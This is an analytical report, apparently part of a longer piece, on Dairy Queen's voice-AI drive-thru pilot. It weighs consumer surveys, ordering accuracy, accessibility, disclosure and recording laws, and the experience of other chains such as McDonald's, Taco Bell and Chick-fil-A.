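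One of them was the Swedish business site Dagens PS, whose article *Snabbmatskedjorna satsar allt på AI, kunderna vill fortfarande ha en människa* (Staunstrup, 2026) added surveys by SurveyMonkey and 8x8, which sells customer-service software. Smart Customer Service's *85% of Consumers Prefer Interacting with Humans vs. AI Agents* gives results from an earlier Metrigy report. EMARKETER's *Consumers want to talk to humans in the drive-thru line* covers a YouGov poll, the only one of the six that was clearly about drive-thru orders.

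| Survey | People asked | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR Technology, June 2026 | 1,000 US adults | AI in restaurants | 27% uncomfortable |
| Metrigy, 2026 | Consumers, number not given | "Human order takers" or AI agents, as Fortune put it | About 80% prefer a person |
| Metrigy, 2025–26 report | Consumers, number not given | Customer service | 84.9% prefer a person |
| YouGov, January, probably 2025 | US adults | Fast-food orders at a drive-thru | 4% prefer an AI chatbot |
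| SurveyMonkey, February 2026 | Americans, number not given | Customer service | 79% strongly prefer a person |
| 8x8, date not given | People in Britain, number not given | A real person or a chatbot | 83% prefer a person, 4% a chatbot |

The PAR and Metrigy results can both be true because customers can prefer a person without being uncomfortable with AI. Suppose 80 of 100 people prefer a person and 27 are uncomfortable with AI. Even if all 27 are among the 80, the other 53 prefer a person but aren't uncomfortable with AI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so 53 is only an illustration, but a large group like this very likely exists.

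PAR sells ordering and till software to restaurants, so it benefits if restaurants believe diners are ready for AI. Its claim that nearly three in four diners are "open" to AI seems to count everyone who didn't report discomfort, including people with no strong feelings. The 14-point fall is too large to be chance if the 2025 survey was about the same size. But "AI in restaurants" covers much more than AI that takes drive-thru orders. For example, 48% of respondents were comfortable with AI that adjusts staffing or plans menus around the stock.

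PAR's respondents were more concerned about losing contact with staff. About 47% said AI goes too far if it replaces most human interaction, and 44% said it does if they can't easily reach a person.

Metrigy's surveys have a different weakness. Its earlier report was about customer service in general, where people often have a billing problem or a broken product, and the 80% in Hong's article may come from a similar question. Someone who wants to discuss a disputed bill with a person may not care whether a person takes their ice cream order. Hong also reports that 22% prefer AI agents. The two figures add up to 102%, so they may come from separate questions.

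Better software might not change many minds. In Metrigy's earlier report, 80.1% still preferred a person to AI even if both were certain to solve their problem, only about five points fewer than without that assurance. But preferences seem to be shifting. Metrigy found that the share preferring AI agents rose by more than four points between the first and second quarters of 2026. Businesses estimated that share at roughly 40%, still well above what customers reported.

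YouGov's question is the most relevant to Dairy Queen, but reports of its results differ. Tokenfeed, which dates the poll to January 2025, reports that 21% of respondents prefer AI, while EMARKETER reports 4%. EMARKETER is probably more reliable because it specializes in this kind of data. In both reports, only a small minority prefer AI.

Lower prices could persuade some of the others. About a third of the people in the 8x8 survey would choose AI if it saved them money. Modern Restaurant Management's *Guests Say You Can’t Automate Hospitality* reports that 49% of diners said lower prices would win them over to a restaurant that relies heavily on technology, while 37% wanted to know that staff were close by. Neither Dairy Queen nor Presto has promised lower prices.

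People may also act differently at a drive-thru than their poll answers suggest. In 2026, mystery shoppers were about as satisfied at AI locations as at ordinary drive-thrus. Customers who mildly prefer ordering from a person may not care enough to drive to another restaurant.

### Mistakes and repeated questions

An article from United Nations University describes two complaints about AI drive-thrus at chains other than Dairy Queen. In a widely shared clip, a bot asked a customer five times in a row what they would drink, and a Reddit user called such a system "loud and inaccurate".

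Presto responds that human accuracy can also fall short when greetings, upselling and correct order entry are all counted, according to NACS. That standard favors the software because failing to suggest a larger size counts against an employee, even if the order is entered perfectly and the customer sees no mistake.

The complaint about repetition has better support than the complaint about wrong food. Mystery shoppers got the right food about as often from voice AI as from drive-thrus in general, but they had to repeat themselves more often. Layne Haaksma, an analyst at Metrigy, told Hong that AI's mistakes "really stick with consumers", which could explain why voice AI has a worse reputation than its accuracy warrants.

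Customers can catch many mistakes when the bot reads the order back or by checking the bag at the window, but neither helps with a wrong answer about ingredients. The Wall Street Journal asked an older version of Presto's bot whether a cheeseburger contained gluten, and it said no. Newer software is probably better at this, but it is still safer for a customer with celiac disease or a food allergy to ask an employee.

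### Human contact and jobs

Schereé Reed, who encountered a voice AI at a Wendy's in Virginia, told WIRED that he was "bewildered" and kept expecting a person to take over. He worries that relying on AI cuts people off from one another. Some restaurant executives share part of that concern. Betz (2026) reports in Fox Business that Chick-fil-A's chief executive regards human interaction as central to the chain's hospitality. Bojangles uses voice AI, but its menu director, Michael Krimmer, thinks people ultimately want to order from a friendly human who gets the order right (The Food Institute's *The Uncanny Valley of Voice AI at the Drive-Thru*).

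Jerry Jacobs, a sociologist at Wharton, offered Hong a partial reply. Employees get tired, make mistakes and often have to follow rigid scripts, so the conversation that AI replaces may not have been very warm. He argues that restaurants could let AI take routine orders while employees greet customers and solve problems. Dairy Queen describes its plan in similar terms, and its customers still meet an employee at the window. But that employee may not have more time to talk if the owner cuts staff.

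The novelty wears off quickly for some customers. In 404 Media's *The Real Future of AI Is Ordering Mid Chicken at Bojangles*, a reporter who ordered from the AI at a Bojangles in South Carolina called it "fine. Banal. Boring even."

The most useful protection is a reliable way to reach a person. White Castle lets customers ask for one at any time, according to WIRED, and the older Presto bot transferred the order to an employee when the Journal's reporter asked. Dairy Queen has not publicly promised the same. A customer who can't complete an order at the speaker can still drive up to the window, or go inside if the restaurant has an open counter.

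Many people also object on behalf of the workers. In YouGov's poll, 51% said they would prefer not to use AI drive-thrus because they "replace human jobs". That wording combines a preference with a reason, so some people may have agreed mainly with the reason. In PAR's survey, transparency has since overtaken job replacement as the main concern about trusting a restaurant's use of AI. A customer at the speaker can't tell whether the owner has cut anyone's hours.

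### Pressure to buy more

The mystery shoppers found that voice AI upsells more than employees do. Software can make the offer every time, even when the line of cars is so long that an employee might skip it.

The usual defense is that a polite offer does no harm because a driver can say no. Charpentier told a friendly anecdote about the extra Snickers. PAR found that 45% of people said they trust AI to suggest personalized offers based on their past orders, up from 33% a year earlier but still less than half.

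Personalized offers could become more intrusive than a question about Snickers. WIRED describes systems that might soon recognize customers as they pull up and time an offer for the day they are most likely to accept it. White Castle's marketing chief, Jamie Richardson, told the magazine that his company never wants "to seem creepy". Neither Dairy Queen nor Presto has said the pilot recognizes returning customers.

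General consumer law bans deceptive sales tactics, such as adding an item the customer refused and charging for it. It doesn't limit how often a restaurant can offer a larger size. A customer's main protection is therefore to check the total before paying.

### Accents, speech impairments and hearing loss

Dairy Queen's first tests covered differences in how customers speak, according to Stone, but the company has not published results for different accents. Overall accuracy could be about 90% even if the software got only half of orders right for the 5% of customers whose speech it handled worst, as long as it got 92% right for everyone else.

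When the system struggles with an unfamiliar accent, the usual backup is an employee on a headset. This works only if the employee steps in quickly. A customer whose order fails three times before a person takes over gets worse service than other customers, even if the food is eventually right.

Software can also help some customers. The system that PYMNTS described at Checkers & Rally's can follow a customer who switches from English to Spanish, which many employees couldn't do.

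Speech impairments are a harder problem. Someone who stutters may pause in the middle of a word or repeat the start of it. An employee would usually understand and wait, but software that treats a short pause as the end of the order will interrupt, and it could mistake a repeated "two" for a second request.

People who are deaf or hard of hearing had trouble with drive-thru speakers long before AI. A screen that shows the order helps if it also displays the software's questions, since otherwise the driver may not know that the system is waiting for an answer. An employee who hears nothing can ask the driver to come forward, but software needs a rule for handling silence.

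The Americans with Disabilities Act covers restaurants whether a person or a machine takes the order. A restaurant must communicate effectively with disabled customers and provide help where they need it, such as taking a written order, unless this would be an undue burden or fundamentally change the service. The restaurant can usually choose the method, provided it works, and it doesn't have to make the voice AI understand everyone. Letting a deaf customer order from a phone screen at the window may well be enough, but sending that customer back to the speaker would be hard to defend.

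Canadian customers have similar rights under human rights laws, which require businesses to accommodate disabled people up to the point of undue hardship.

### Must the restaurant say the voice is a machine?

Restaurants in most US states probably don't have to tell customers that an AI is taking their order. No federal law specifically requires it, although a system that claimed to be human might break the general ban on deceptive business practices.

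Laws in Utah and Maine could apply to AI ordering at a drive-thru. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to deal with customers must say so if a customer clearly asks whether they are talking to a person. It doesn't have to volunteer this, except in certain licensed professions. Maine's law, which took effect in September 2025, applies whether or not the customer asks. It bars a business from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business gives clear notice. The law covers spoken conversation as well as text.

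California has had a law against deceptive sales bots since 2019, but it applies to bots online, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary drive-thru speaker. The state's newer law on companion chatbots excludes some customer-service uses. The lawyers Loring and Ramsden (2026) write in *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* that drive-thru ordering may fall outside that law too, but they advise companies to check.

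Charpentier could confirm that the voice was a machine only by asking at the window. Neither Utah's law nor Maine's applies in North Carolina. Utah's would have required the restaurant to tell her if she asked. Maine's might have required it to tell her from the start, because a voice that natural could fool many customers. An obviously robotic voice would be less likely to need a notice in Maine.

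The companies have not named the 25 or so states and provinces in the pilot, so it isn't publicly known whether they include Utah or Maine. Dairy Queen could avoid the question by having the software introduce itself as an automated assistant everywhere. The introduction would add a second or two to each order and would suit the 43% of people in PAR's survey who chose transparency as the most important factor in trusting a restaurant's use of AI.

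### May it record and analyze speech?

A restaurant that tells customers about the AI may still need their consent to record them, depending on the state. US federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, and the restaurant is a party. Some states are stricter. California generally requires everyone's consent, and Loring and Ramsden list Florida, Pennsylvania and Illinois among the states with their own recording laws.

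None of the court cases described here involves Dairy Queen or Presto. In the closest one, *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, Eliza Taylor phoned in an order to a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave an automated voice her name, address and credit card number. She says she thought she was dealing only with Domino's. The voice belonged to ConverseNow, whose software also takes drive-thru orders (Wilson Sonsini, 2025).

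The main dispute was whether ConverseNow counted as an outsider listening in. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared two older cases in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In one, a man taped his own phone call, which wasn't eavesdropping because he was part of the conversation. In the other, a woman had someone else secretly listen to her call with her former husband, which could be illegal. ConverseNow argued that it was a tool Domino's used, like the tape recorder.

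Illston disagreed. She considered whether the supplier was capable of using the conversation for its own purposes. ConverseNow's website and privacy policy described using calls to improve its products, which a tape recorder can't do, and live agents sometimes helped the software learn. Other judges have treated suppliers as an extension of the business that hired them, so a different court might have ruled for ConverseNow.

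The ruling in August 2025 only let the case continue. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Loring and Ramsden stress that the ruling didn't decide whether ConverseNow had broken the law. ConverseNow agreed to settle in June 2026, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026).

Illston's reasoning could matter to Presto if any of the restaurants in the pilot are in California. Gee Lefevre, Presto's former chief executive, wanted the software to learn from unusual orders, and some versions of the product use off-site agents. A customer could cite both facts to argue that Presto, like ConverseNow, is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes. Presto's contracts and technical settings might show whether that is true, but the companies haven't published them.

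A drive-thru customer would also have a weaker claim under another section of the law that Taylor used, which protects only confidential conversations. ConverseNow argued that there was no privacy interest "in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", but Illston focused on Taylor's personal and card details. A driver who orders a Blizzard at a speaker usually gives neither, and people in the next car may hear the order. The section on intercepting messages doesn't require the conversation to be confidential, so that claim would be easier to bring.

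Customers can sue restaurants along with their suppliers. Squire Patton Boggs (2025) warns that a business using such software could be liable for aiding a violation, and National Law Review's *PIZZA PRIVACY PROBLEM* describes a separate suit that names both Domino's and ConverseNow. A Dairy Queen franchisee would therefore benefit from knowing who pays for a lawyer if a customer sues over the pilot.

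Companies have won some of these cases too. Loring and Ramsden cite a federal appeals court's decision in favor of the shoe company Converse, which is unrelated to ConverseNow. In June 2026, a California judge also ruled for Papa John's, finding that one section of the state's law doesn't cover calls in which one side uses an internet phone system (Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026)). That section would be hard to apply to a drive-thru order, which involves no phone call, but Taylor relied on other sections.

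A restaurant could avoid much of this uncertainty by telling drivers, before they order, that a supplier records and processes what they say. Drivers who object would then need another way to order, such as at the window. Loring and Ramsden point out that such a notice may carry more weight than one in an online privacy policy, which few people would read from their car.

### Voiceprints

Illinois has a separate law on biometric data, including voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. A company must give written notice and get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, and it must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data.

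In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer claimed that the chain's drive-thru AI broke this law by collecting voiceprints to interpret orders and recognize repeat customers (Bradley-Smith and Edwards, 2023). The suit sought $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or deliberate one, QSR Web reported.

McDonald's replied that its system recognized speech but couldn't recognize speakers. Software can work out that somebody said "two Blizzards" without knowing who said it. Soon after McDonald's asked the judge to rule in its favor on this ground, the two sides agreed to drop the case, according to Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023). Jones Day represented McDonald's, so its account makes the defense look strong. Bradley-Smith and Edwards note that the parties didn't say whether they had reached a private deal.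 Mealey's *Customer, McDonald's* reports that the dismissal was with prejudice, which means Carpenter can't bring the same claim again.

The dismissal didn't settle the question for other companies. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta Fights Uphill To Nix BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* that a judge said in May 2026 she was inclined to let an Illinois woman's voiceprint claim against Meta continue. Software that only turns speech into an order is probably safe under the Illinois law. To recognize regular customers by voice in Illinois, Presto or a franchisee would almost certainly need written consent, which is hard to get from drivers in a moving line.

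### The rules in Canada

The pilot also includes Canadian provinces, where the rules on announcing an AI are no stricter than in most US states. Canada has no general federal law requiring restaurants to tell customers they are talking to an AI. A bill to regulate some AI systems died in Parliament in January 2025, and it was aimed mainly at more complex software than a drive-thru order-taker.

Privacy law gives Canadian customers more protection. Under federal law, a business generally needs a customer's knowledge and consent to collect personal information, and the purpose must be one a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have similar laws. The federal privacy commissioner advises companies that record phone calls to tell customers at the start that they are recording and why. A drive-thru that keeps recordings of identifiable customers would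 be wise to do the same.

A recording of a drive-thru order could identify a customer if it is linked to a payment card, loyalty account or license plate, though the order alone may not. Quebec has the strictest rules on voiceprints. Businesses there must notify the province's privacy regulator and get customers' express consent before identifying them by voice.

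## Why have other chains expanded, restarted or refused?

McDonald's dropped voice AI in 2024 and is now bringing it back. Taco Bell kept expanding its use after embarrassing failures in 2025, Checkers & Rally's has used it for about five years, and Chick-fil-A has ruled it out. Early mistakes slowed McDonald's and Taco Bell but didn't make them abandon the technology permanently. Its spread seems to depend more on whether restaurants are busy enough for it to save paid hours, and whether the chain's locations have similar systems that the software can connect to. Dairy Queen is weaker than McDonald's in both respects.

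### McDonald's, from IBM to Google

McDonald's began testing IBM's ordering system in 2021 and tried it at more than 100 US restaurants before ending the test in 2024. The company wanted more than 95% of orders to be correct before it expanded, according to Nation's Restaurant News, but a 2022 report from the brokerage BTIG put accuracy in the low 80s. The Independent reported that BTIG analyst Peter Saleh found little improvement a year later, and that franchisees weren't getting much value from the test.

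Customers' videos made the system's mistakes famous. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* (2026) lists nine sweet teas on one order, butter added to an ice cream order and a bill for hundreds of dollars. The accuracy figures are enough to explain the decision, even without the bad publicity. At 83% accuracy, a drive-thru with 800 orders a day would get about 136 wrong.

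When McDonald's ended its test of AI drive-thru ordering with IBM, it said it was confident that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future, as quoted in ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. It already had a partnership with Google, which began in 2023.

In June 2026, McDonald's unveiled ArchIQ, an AI system for running its restaurants. The company was testing the system's drive-thru voice, nicknamed Archy, with Google at five locations, according to Restaurant Business' *McDonald’s next evolution includes menu, service and technology upgrades*. Archy takes orders in English and Spanish, shows the final order on a screen and can respond to repeat customers who ask for their "usual," according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026), which describes a franchise owner's video of it.

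The same franchise owner wrote on X that the system had handled more than a million orders, about 90% of them without an employee's help. If all of them came from the five test locations, each location averaged about 200,000 orders, which would take more than six months even at 1,000 drive-thru orders a day. Either the tests began well before June or the million includes orders from elsewhere.

In September, McDonald's also reported a figure of about 90%, but for accuracy. That would be a clear improvement on the low 80s, although a stock analyst made the earlier estimate and McDonald's supplied the newer figure. It is still below the 95% McDonald's once wanted before expanding. McDonald's may expect Archy to improve before the US rollout starts in 2027, or it may have decided that 90% is good enough.

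The technology has changed since the IBM test began, when large language models were not yet good at open-ended conversation. According to the franchise owner, IBM's system grew out of a model that McDonald's had developed in-house and sold because it "wasn't good enough".

Besides taking orders, the new system, ArchIQ, tracks stock and helps schedule staff. McDonald's is also installing scales that weigh bags to catch missing items, a mistake that voice AI can't prevent. The scales are in 10,000 restaurants and should be in 20,000 by 2028, as Durbin (2026) reported in *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*.

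The financial case is much larger too, though voice AI is only part of it:

| McDonald's plan | Company's figure |
|---|---|
| Work that Archy could save | At least 50 hours a week per restaurant |
| Extra spending by a US franchisee, before support | $800,000 over time |
| Yearly cash benefit for an average US restaurant | About $100,000 |
| Support for franchisees through 2036 | $8.5 billion |

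At $15 an hour, 50 hours of labor a week is worth about $39,000 a year. But McDonald's chief financial officer, Ian Borden, said the company doesn't intend to reduce staffing, and employees who move to breading chicken still have to be paid. The $100,000 in annual savings combines savings from ArchIQ, the supply chain and marketing, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Without support, a franchisee would need eight years to recover the $800,000 cost. McDonald's will cover part of it through rent relief and capital, which should make the plan easier to accept.

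McDonald's executives also said customers at the test sites were more satisfied than the national average, as Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) reports. But the five restaurants chosen for the test could easily have scored above average before they started using Archy.

Online reactions to Archy in June were mostly negative, and many people said they preferred a human, much as many had after Dairy Queen's announcement in April. McDonald's still confirmed its rollout plans three months later. An online backlash to an announcement is therefore a poor predictor of whether a chain will go ahead.

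### Taco Bell after the failures of 2025

Taco Bell's parent company, Yum! Brands, announced a large expansion of AI drive-thru ordering just over a month after McDonald's ended its IBM test. Yum said more than two years of testing had made it confident in the technology, and it had also begun trials at five KFC restaurants in Australia, Fortune reported in July 2024.

The next summer, in a widely shared video, a customer appeared to crash Taco Bell's system by ordering 18,000 cups of water. Dane Mathews, the chain's digital and technology chief, told the Wall Street Journal in August 2025 that the results had been mixed. Restaurant Dive, citing the Journal, later wrote that inconsistent performance had forced Taco Bell to rethink its adoption of the technology.

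Mathews told the Journal that Taco Bell would coach its teams on when to use voice AI and when to monitor it or step in, which was the clearest change the company described. He said employees might do better than AI at very busy restaurants with long lines. This approach is sensible for a system that works well in some conditions and badly in others, but it limits how much staff time the chain can save.

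Taco Bell then kept expanding with the same supplier. It had the software in about 600 restaurants in 2025 and more than 890 in 38 states by July 2026, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026). That is still only a little over a tenth of its US restaurants. PYMNTS still reported "more than 890" in October, so growth may have slowed over the summer, or the company may not have updated the figure.

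Neither Taco Bell nor its supplier, Omilia, appears to have published accuracy figures from before and after the rethink. Employees had to step in on 30% of mystery shoppers' visits to the chain's AI locations in January 2025, and there is no comparable public figure for Taco Bell alone since then. So it is hard to tell how much of the expansion came from better software and how much from choosing restaurants where the software worked well.

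Yum's own technology probably helped. In 2025 Yum launched Byte, a platform that includes point-of-sale and kitchen software, and began working with the chipmaker Nvidia on AI for drive-thrus and phone orders. A company that controls the point-of-sale software can add menu items or fix a faulty item code for many restaurants at once.

### Checkers & Rally's and the question of its supplier

Checkers & Rally's was one of the first large chains to use voice AI. Presto supplied it at first, reselling Hi Auto's software.

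PYMNTS reported that the chain's voice AI had handled more than 11 million orders in 2026 by early December, and that the share needing help from the crew had halved since January. The improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate. At a restaurant with 200 orders a day, a fall from 20% to 10% would mean 20 fewer interruptions a day, while a fall from 4% to 2% would mean only four fewer.

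Checkers & Rally's current supplier is probably Hi Auto, which features the chain's managers in its marketing and whose technology was in the chain's restaurants from the start. Checkers may therefore have dropped Presto and begun buying directly from Hi Auto, without changing much of the software. But neither the chain nor Presto seems to have announced a split, and some restaurants could have kept a different supplier. If Checkers did leave Presto, that would be stronger evidence about Presto's old business of reselling software than about the product Dairy Queen now uses.

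The chain plans to have voice AI in more than 360 drive-thrus, about half of its restaurants, by the end of March 2027. If all of its current 1.1 million monthly orders came from 360 drive-thrus, each would handle about 100 a day. The actual average is probably higher, because the chain hasn't reached 360 yet. Even so, this estimate suggests a restaurant doesn't need the sales of a McDonald's to use voice AI.

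Most Checkers restaurants have no dining room, so nearly all of their customers order from a car or at a walk-up window. That gives Checkers an advantage over many Dairy Queens, where somebody still has to take orders at a busy counter.

### Why Chick-fil-A refused

In October 2026, Chick-fil-A's chief executive, Andrew Cathy, said the chain would continue to have people take drive-thru orders because human interaction is central to its hospitality, Betz reported. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Chick-fil-A takes a stand against fast-food drive-thru AI trend* (2026) gives the same account.

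A chain known for its service could lose some of what customers pay for if it automates ordering. Taking the order is usually the longest conversation a drive-thru employee has with a customer, and during it the employee can notice that a parent is struggling with a crying child, explain an unfamiliar item or apologize for a long wait. The exchange at the window is much shorter, and the employee is often handling money and food at the same time.

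McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, wrote in *Our Next Era of Growth & Productivity* (Kempczinski, 2026) that automation leaves fewer opportunities for customers to connect with staff, which raises the standard for the contact that remains. McDonald's responded with more hospitality training. But if Kempczinski is right, Chick-fil-A could also stand out more as its competitors automate, just by keeping its staff in their current roles.

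Chick-fil-A also has less to gain from AI ordering than most chains. Its employees often walk along the line of cars with tablets and take orders face to face, so several customers can order at once and nobody has to shout into a speaker over engine noise. A typical stand-alone restaurant sells more than $9 million of food a year, which pays for a large crew. Saving seven hours of work a day matters much less there than at a restaurant with a tenth of the sales.

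The argument depends on the conversation being a good one, but a tired employee doing two jobs may not provide that. Most Dairy Queen owners couldn't afford to send several people out to the cars, so they face a different choice from Cathy's.

### Other chains that use Presto

Presto's other customers have the experience most relevant to Dairy Queen, but they have published little about it. The best known are Carl's Jr. and Hardee's, both owned by CKE Restaurants. In June 2024, The Independent listed the two chains among those testing or using drive-thru AI. Taco John's and Fazoli's also use Presto.

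None of these chains appears to have published accuracy, handoff or sales figures for Presto's current software. Chains rarely announce that they have dropped a supplier, so a list of former customers is hard to compile. Checkers is the only well-documented case of a chain replacing Presto's voice AI.

Presto's pilots don't seem to have spread far. Early in 2026 it was in "hundreds" of restaurants across 12 brands, which means at most 999 restaurants, or an average of about 83 per brand. CKE and its franchisees alone had nearly 2,800 restaurants in 2023, so most of those restaurants can't have been using Presto.

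This means Presto has not yet shown it can take a chain as large as Dairy Queen from a pilot to most of its drive-thrus. The software may not be at fault, since some of the brands are small, others may have signed up recently, and the old company's near-collapse in 2024 would have made any franchisee cautious.

### How common voice AI is

In February 2026, the National Restaurant Association, the US industry's main trade group, reported that 26% of restaurant operators used some kind of AI. Marketing was the most common use, and only 6% of restaurants used AI for customer orders, according to Restaurant Dive. The 6% figure includes full-service restaurants and may include phone or online orders, so it measures something different from the early 2026 estimate that 6% of fast-food locations had voice AI at the drive-thru.

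The largest published deployments are still small compared with the industry:

| Chain | Supplier | Restaurants with voice AI | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taco Bell | Omilia | More than 890 | Further expansion, no number given |
| Bojangles | Hi Auto | Nearly 500 | 100 more by mid-2027 |
| Checkers & Rally's | Probably Hi Auto | Fewer than 360 | More than 360 by the end of March 2027 |
| McDonald's | Google | 5 in June 2026 | US rollout from 2027 |
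| Dairy Queen | Presto | Several dozen planned in April 2026 | About 3,000, according to Presto, with no date |
| Chick-fil-A | None | 0 | None |

Bojangles has voice AI in more than half of its restaurants, a larger share than the other chains. It signed a multi-year extension with Hi Auto in October, and the system takes over a million orders a week with a "98% success rate", according to QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026). That rate comes from the companies' news release and probably refers to orders finished without a handoff to an employee, since mystery shoppers found mistakes in far more than 2% of orders. The renewal is better evidence than the rate, because Bojangles has years of its own sales and payroll records to judge from.

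Hi Auto operates in about 1,000 restaurants in four countries, The Next Web reports. Taco Bell's deployments bring the total to roughly 1,900. Even if all of Hi Auto's were in the US, that would be only about 1.5% of the 130,000 US drive-thrus in Presto's 2023 estimate. A full rollout at McDonald's, which has more than 13,000 US restaurants, would add more restaurants than all the existing deployments combined.

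### What is different about Dairy Queen

Dairy Queen's menu is harder for software to handle than a short list of burgers, but Taco Bell expanded its AI ordering even though its customers also ask for many changes. Differences in menus and stock between stores are a bigger difficulty. Mistakes are also expensive to fix, because a Blizzard made with the wrong candy has to be thrown away, whereas an employee can add a forgotten sauce in seconds.

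Summer crowds make voice AI attractive because owners have to hire and train many people at once. But Mathews's comments suggest that Taco Bell had the least confidence in it when lines were long. A hot Saturday with large families ordering different Blizzards would be a harder test than Free Cone Day was. An owner could switch the software off during the rush, but that is when it could save the most staff hours.

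Restaurant size may matter even more. An average US McDonald's sells about $4 million of food a year, roughly four times as much as an average Grill & Chill. If savings were proportional to sales, the 50 hours a week that McDonald's expects to save would become about 12.5 at a Grill & Chill, or a little under two hours a day. An owner paying $15 an hour would need to save about two hours a day to cover the lowest of Presto's estimated 2023 fees. Many Treats stores would save less, and some Dairy Queens in cold states close for the winter.

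McDonald's is also helping its franchisees pay for new technology, while Dairy Queen has not announced any financial support. A franchisee with one or two restaurants has less money to risk on a system that may not pay off, and less power to negotiate the price. Dairy Queen could reduce that risk by sharing the first year's fee or by charging seasonal stores only for the months they are open.

Finally, McDonald's and Yum are building voice AI into systems they plan to use across their restaurants. *QSRs move beyond tech testing to launch* (Gritton, 2026) describes a survey of 147 executives at large fast-food companies, according to which the benefits of restaurant technology often depend on this kind of integration. Coresight, the research firm behind the survey, found that only about half of operators get meaningful benefits from even the most widely used technologies. Coresight produced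 the report with two companies that sell restaurant equipment, so its enthusiasm for connected systems is unsurprising, but the low share of operators that benefit is less favorable to those companies.

Phil Crawford, Dairy Queen's new technology chief, wants to build a single commerce system. If franchisees adopt it, Presto could connect its software once and reuse most of that work. Until then, each franchisee with a different till or local menu could make the rollout slower and more expensive.
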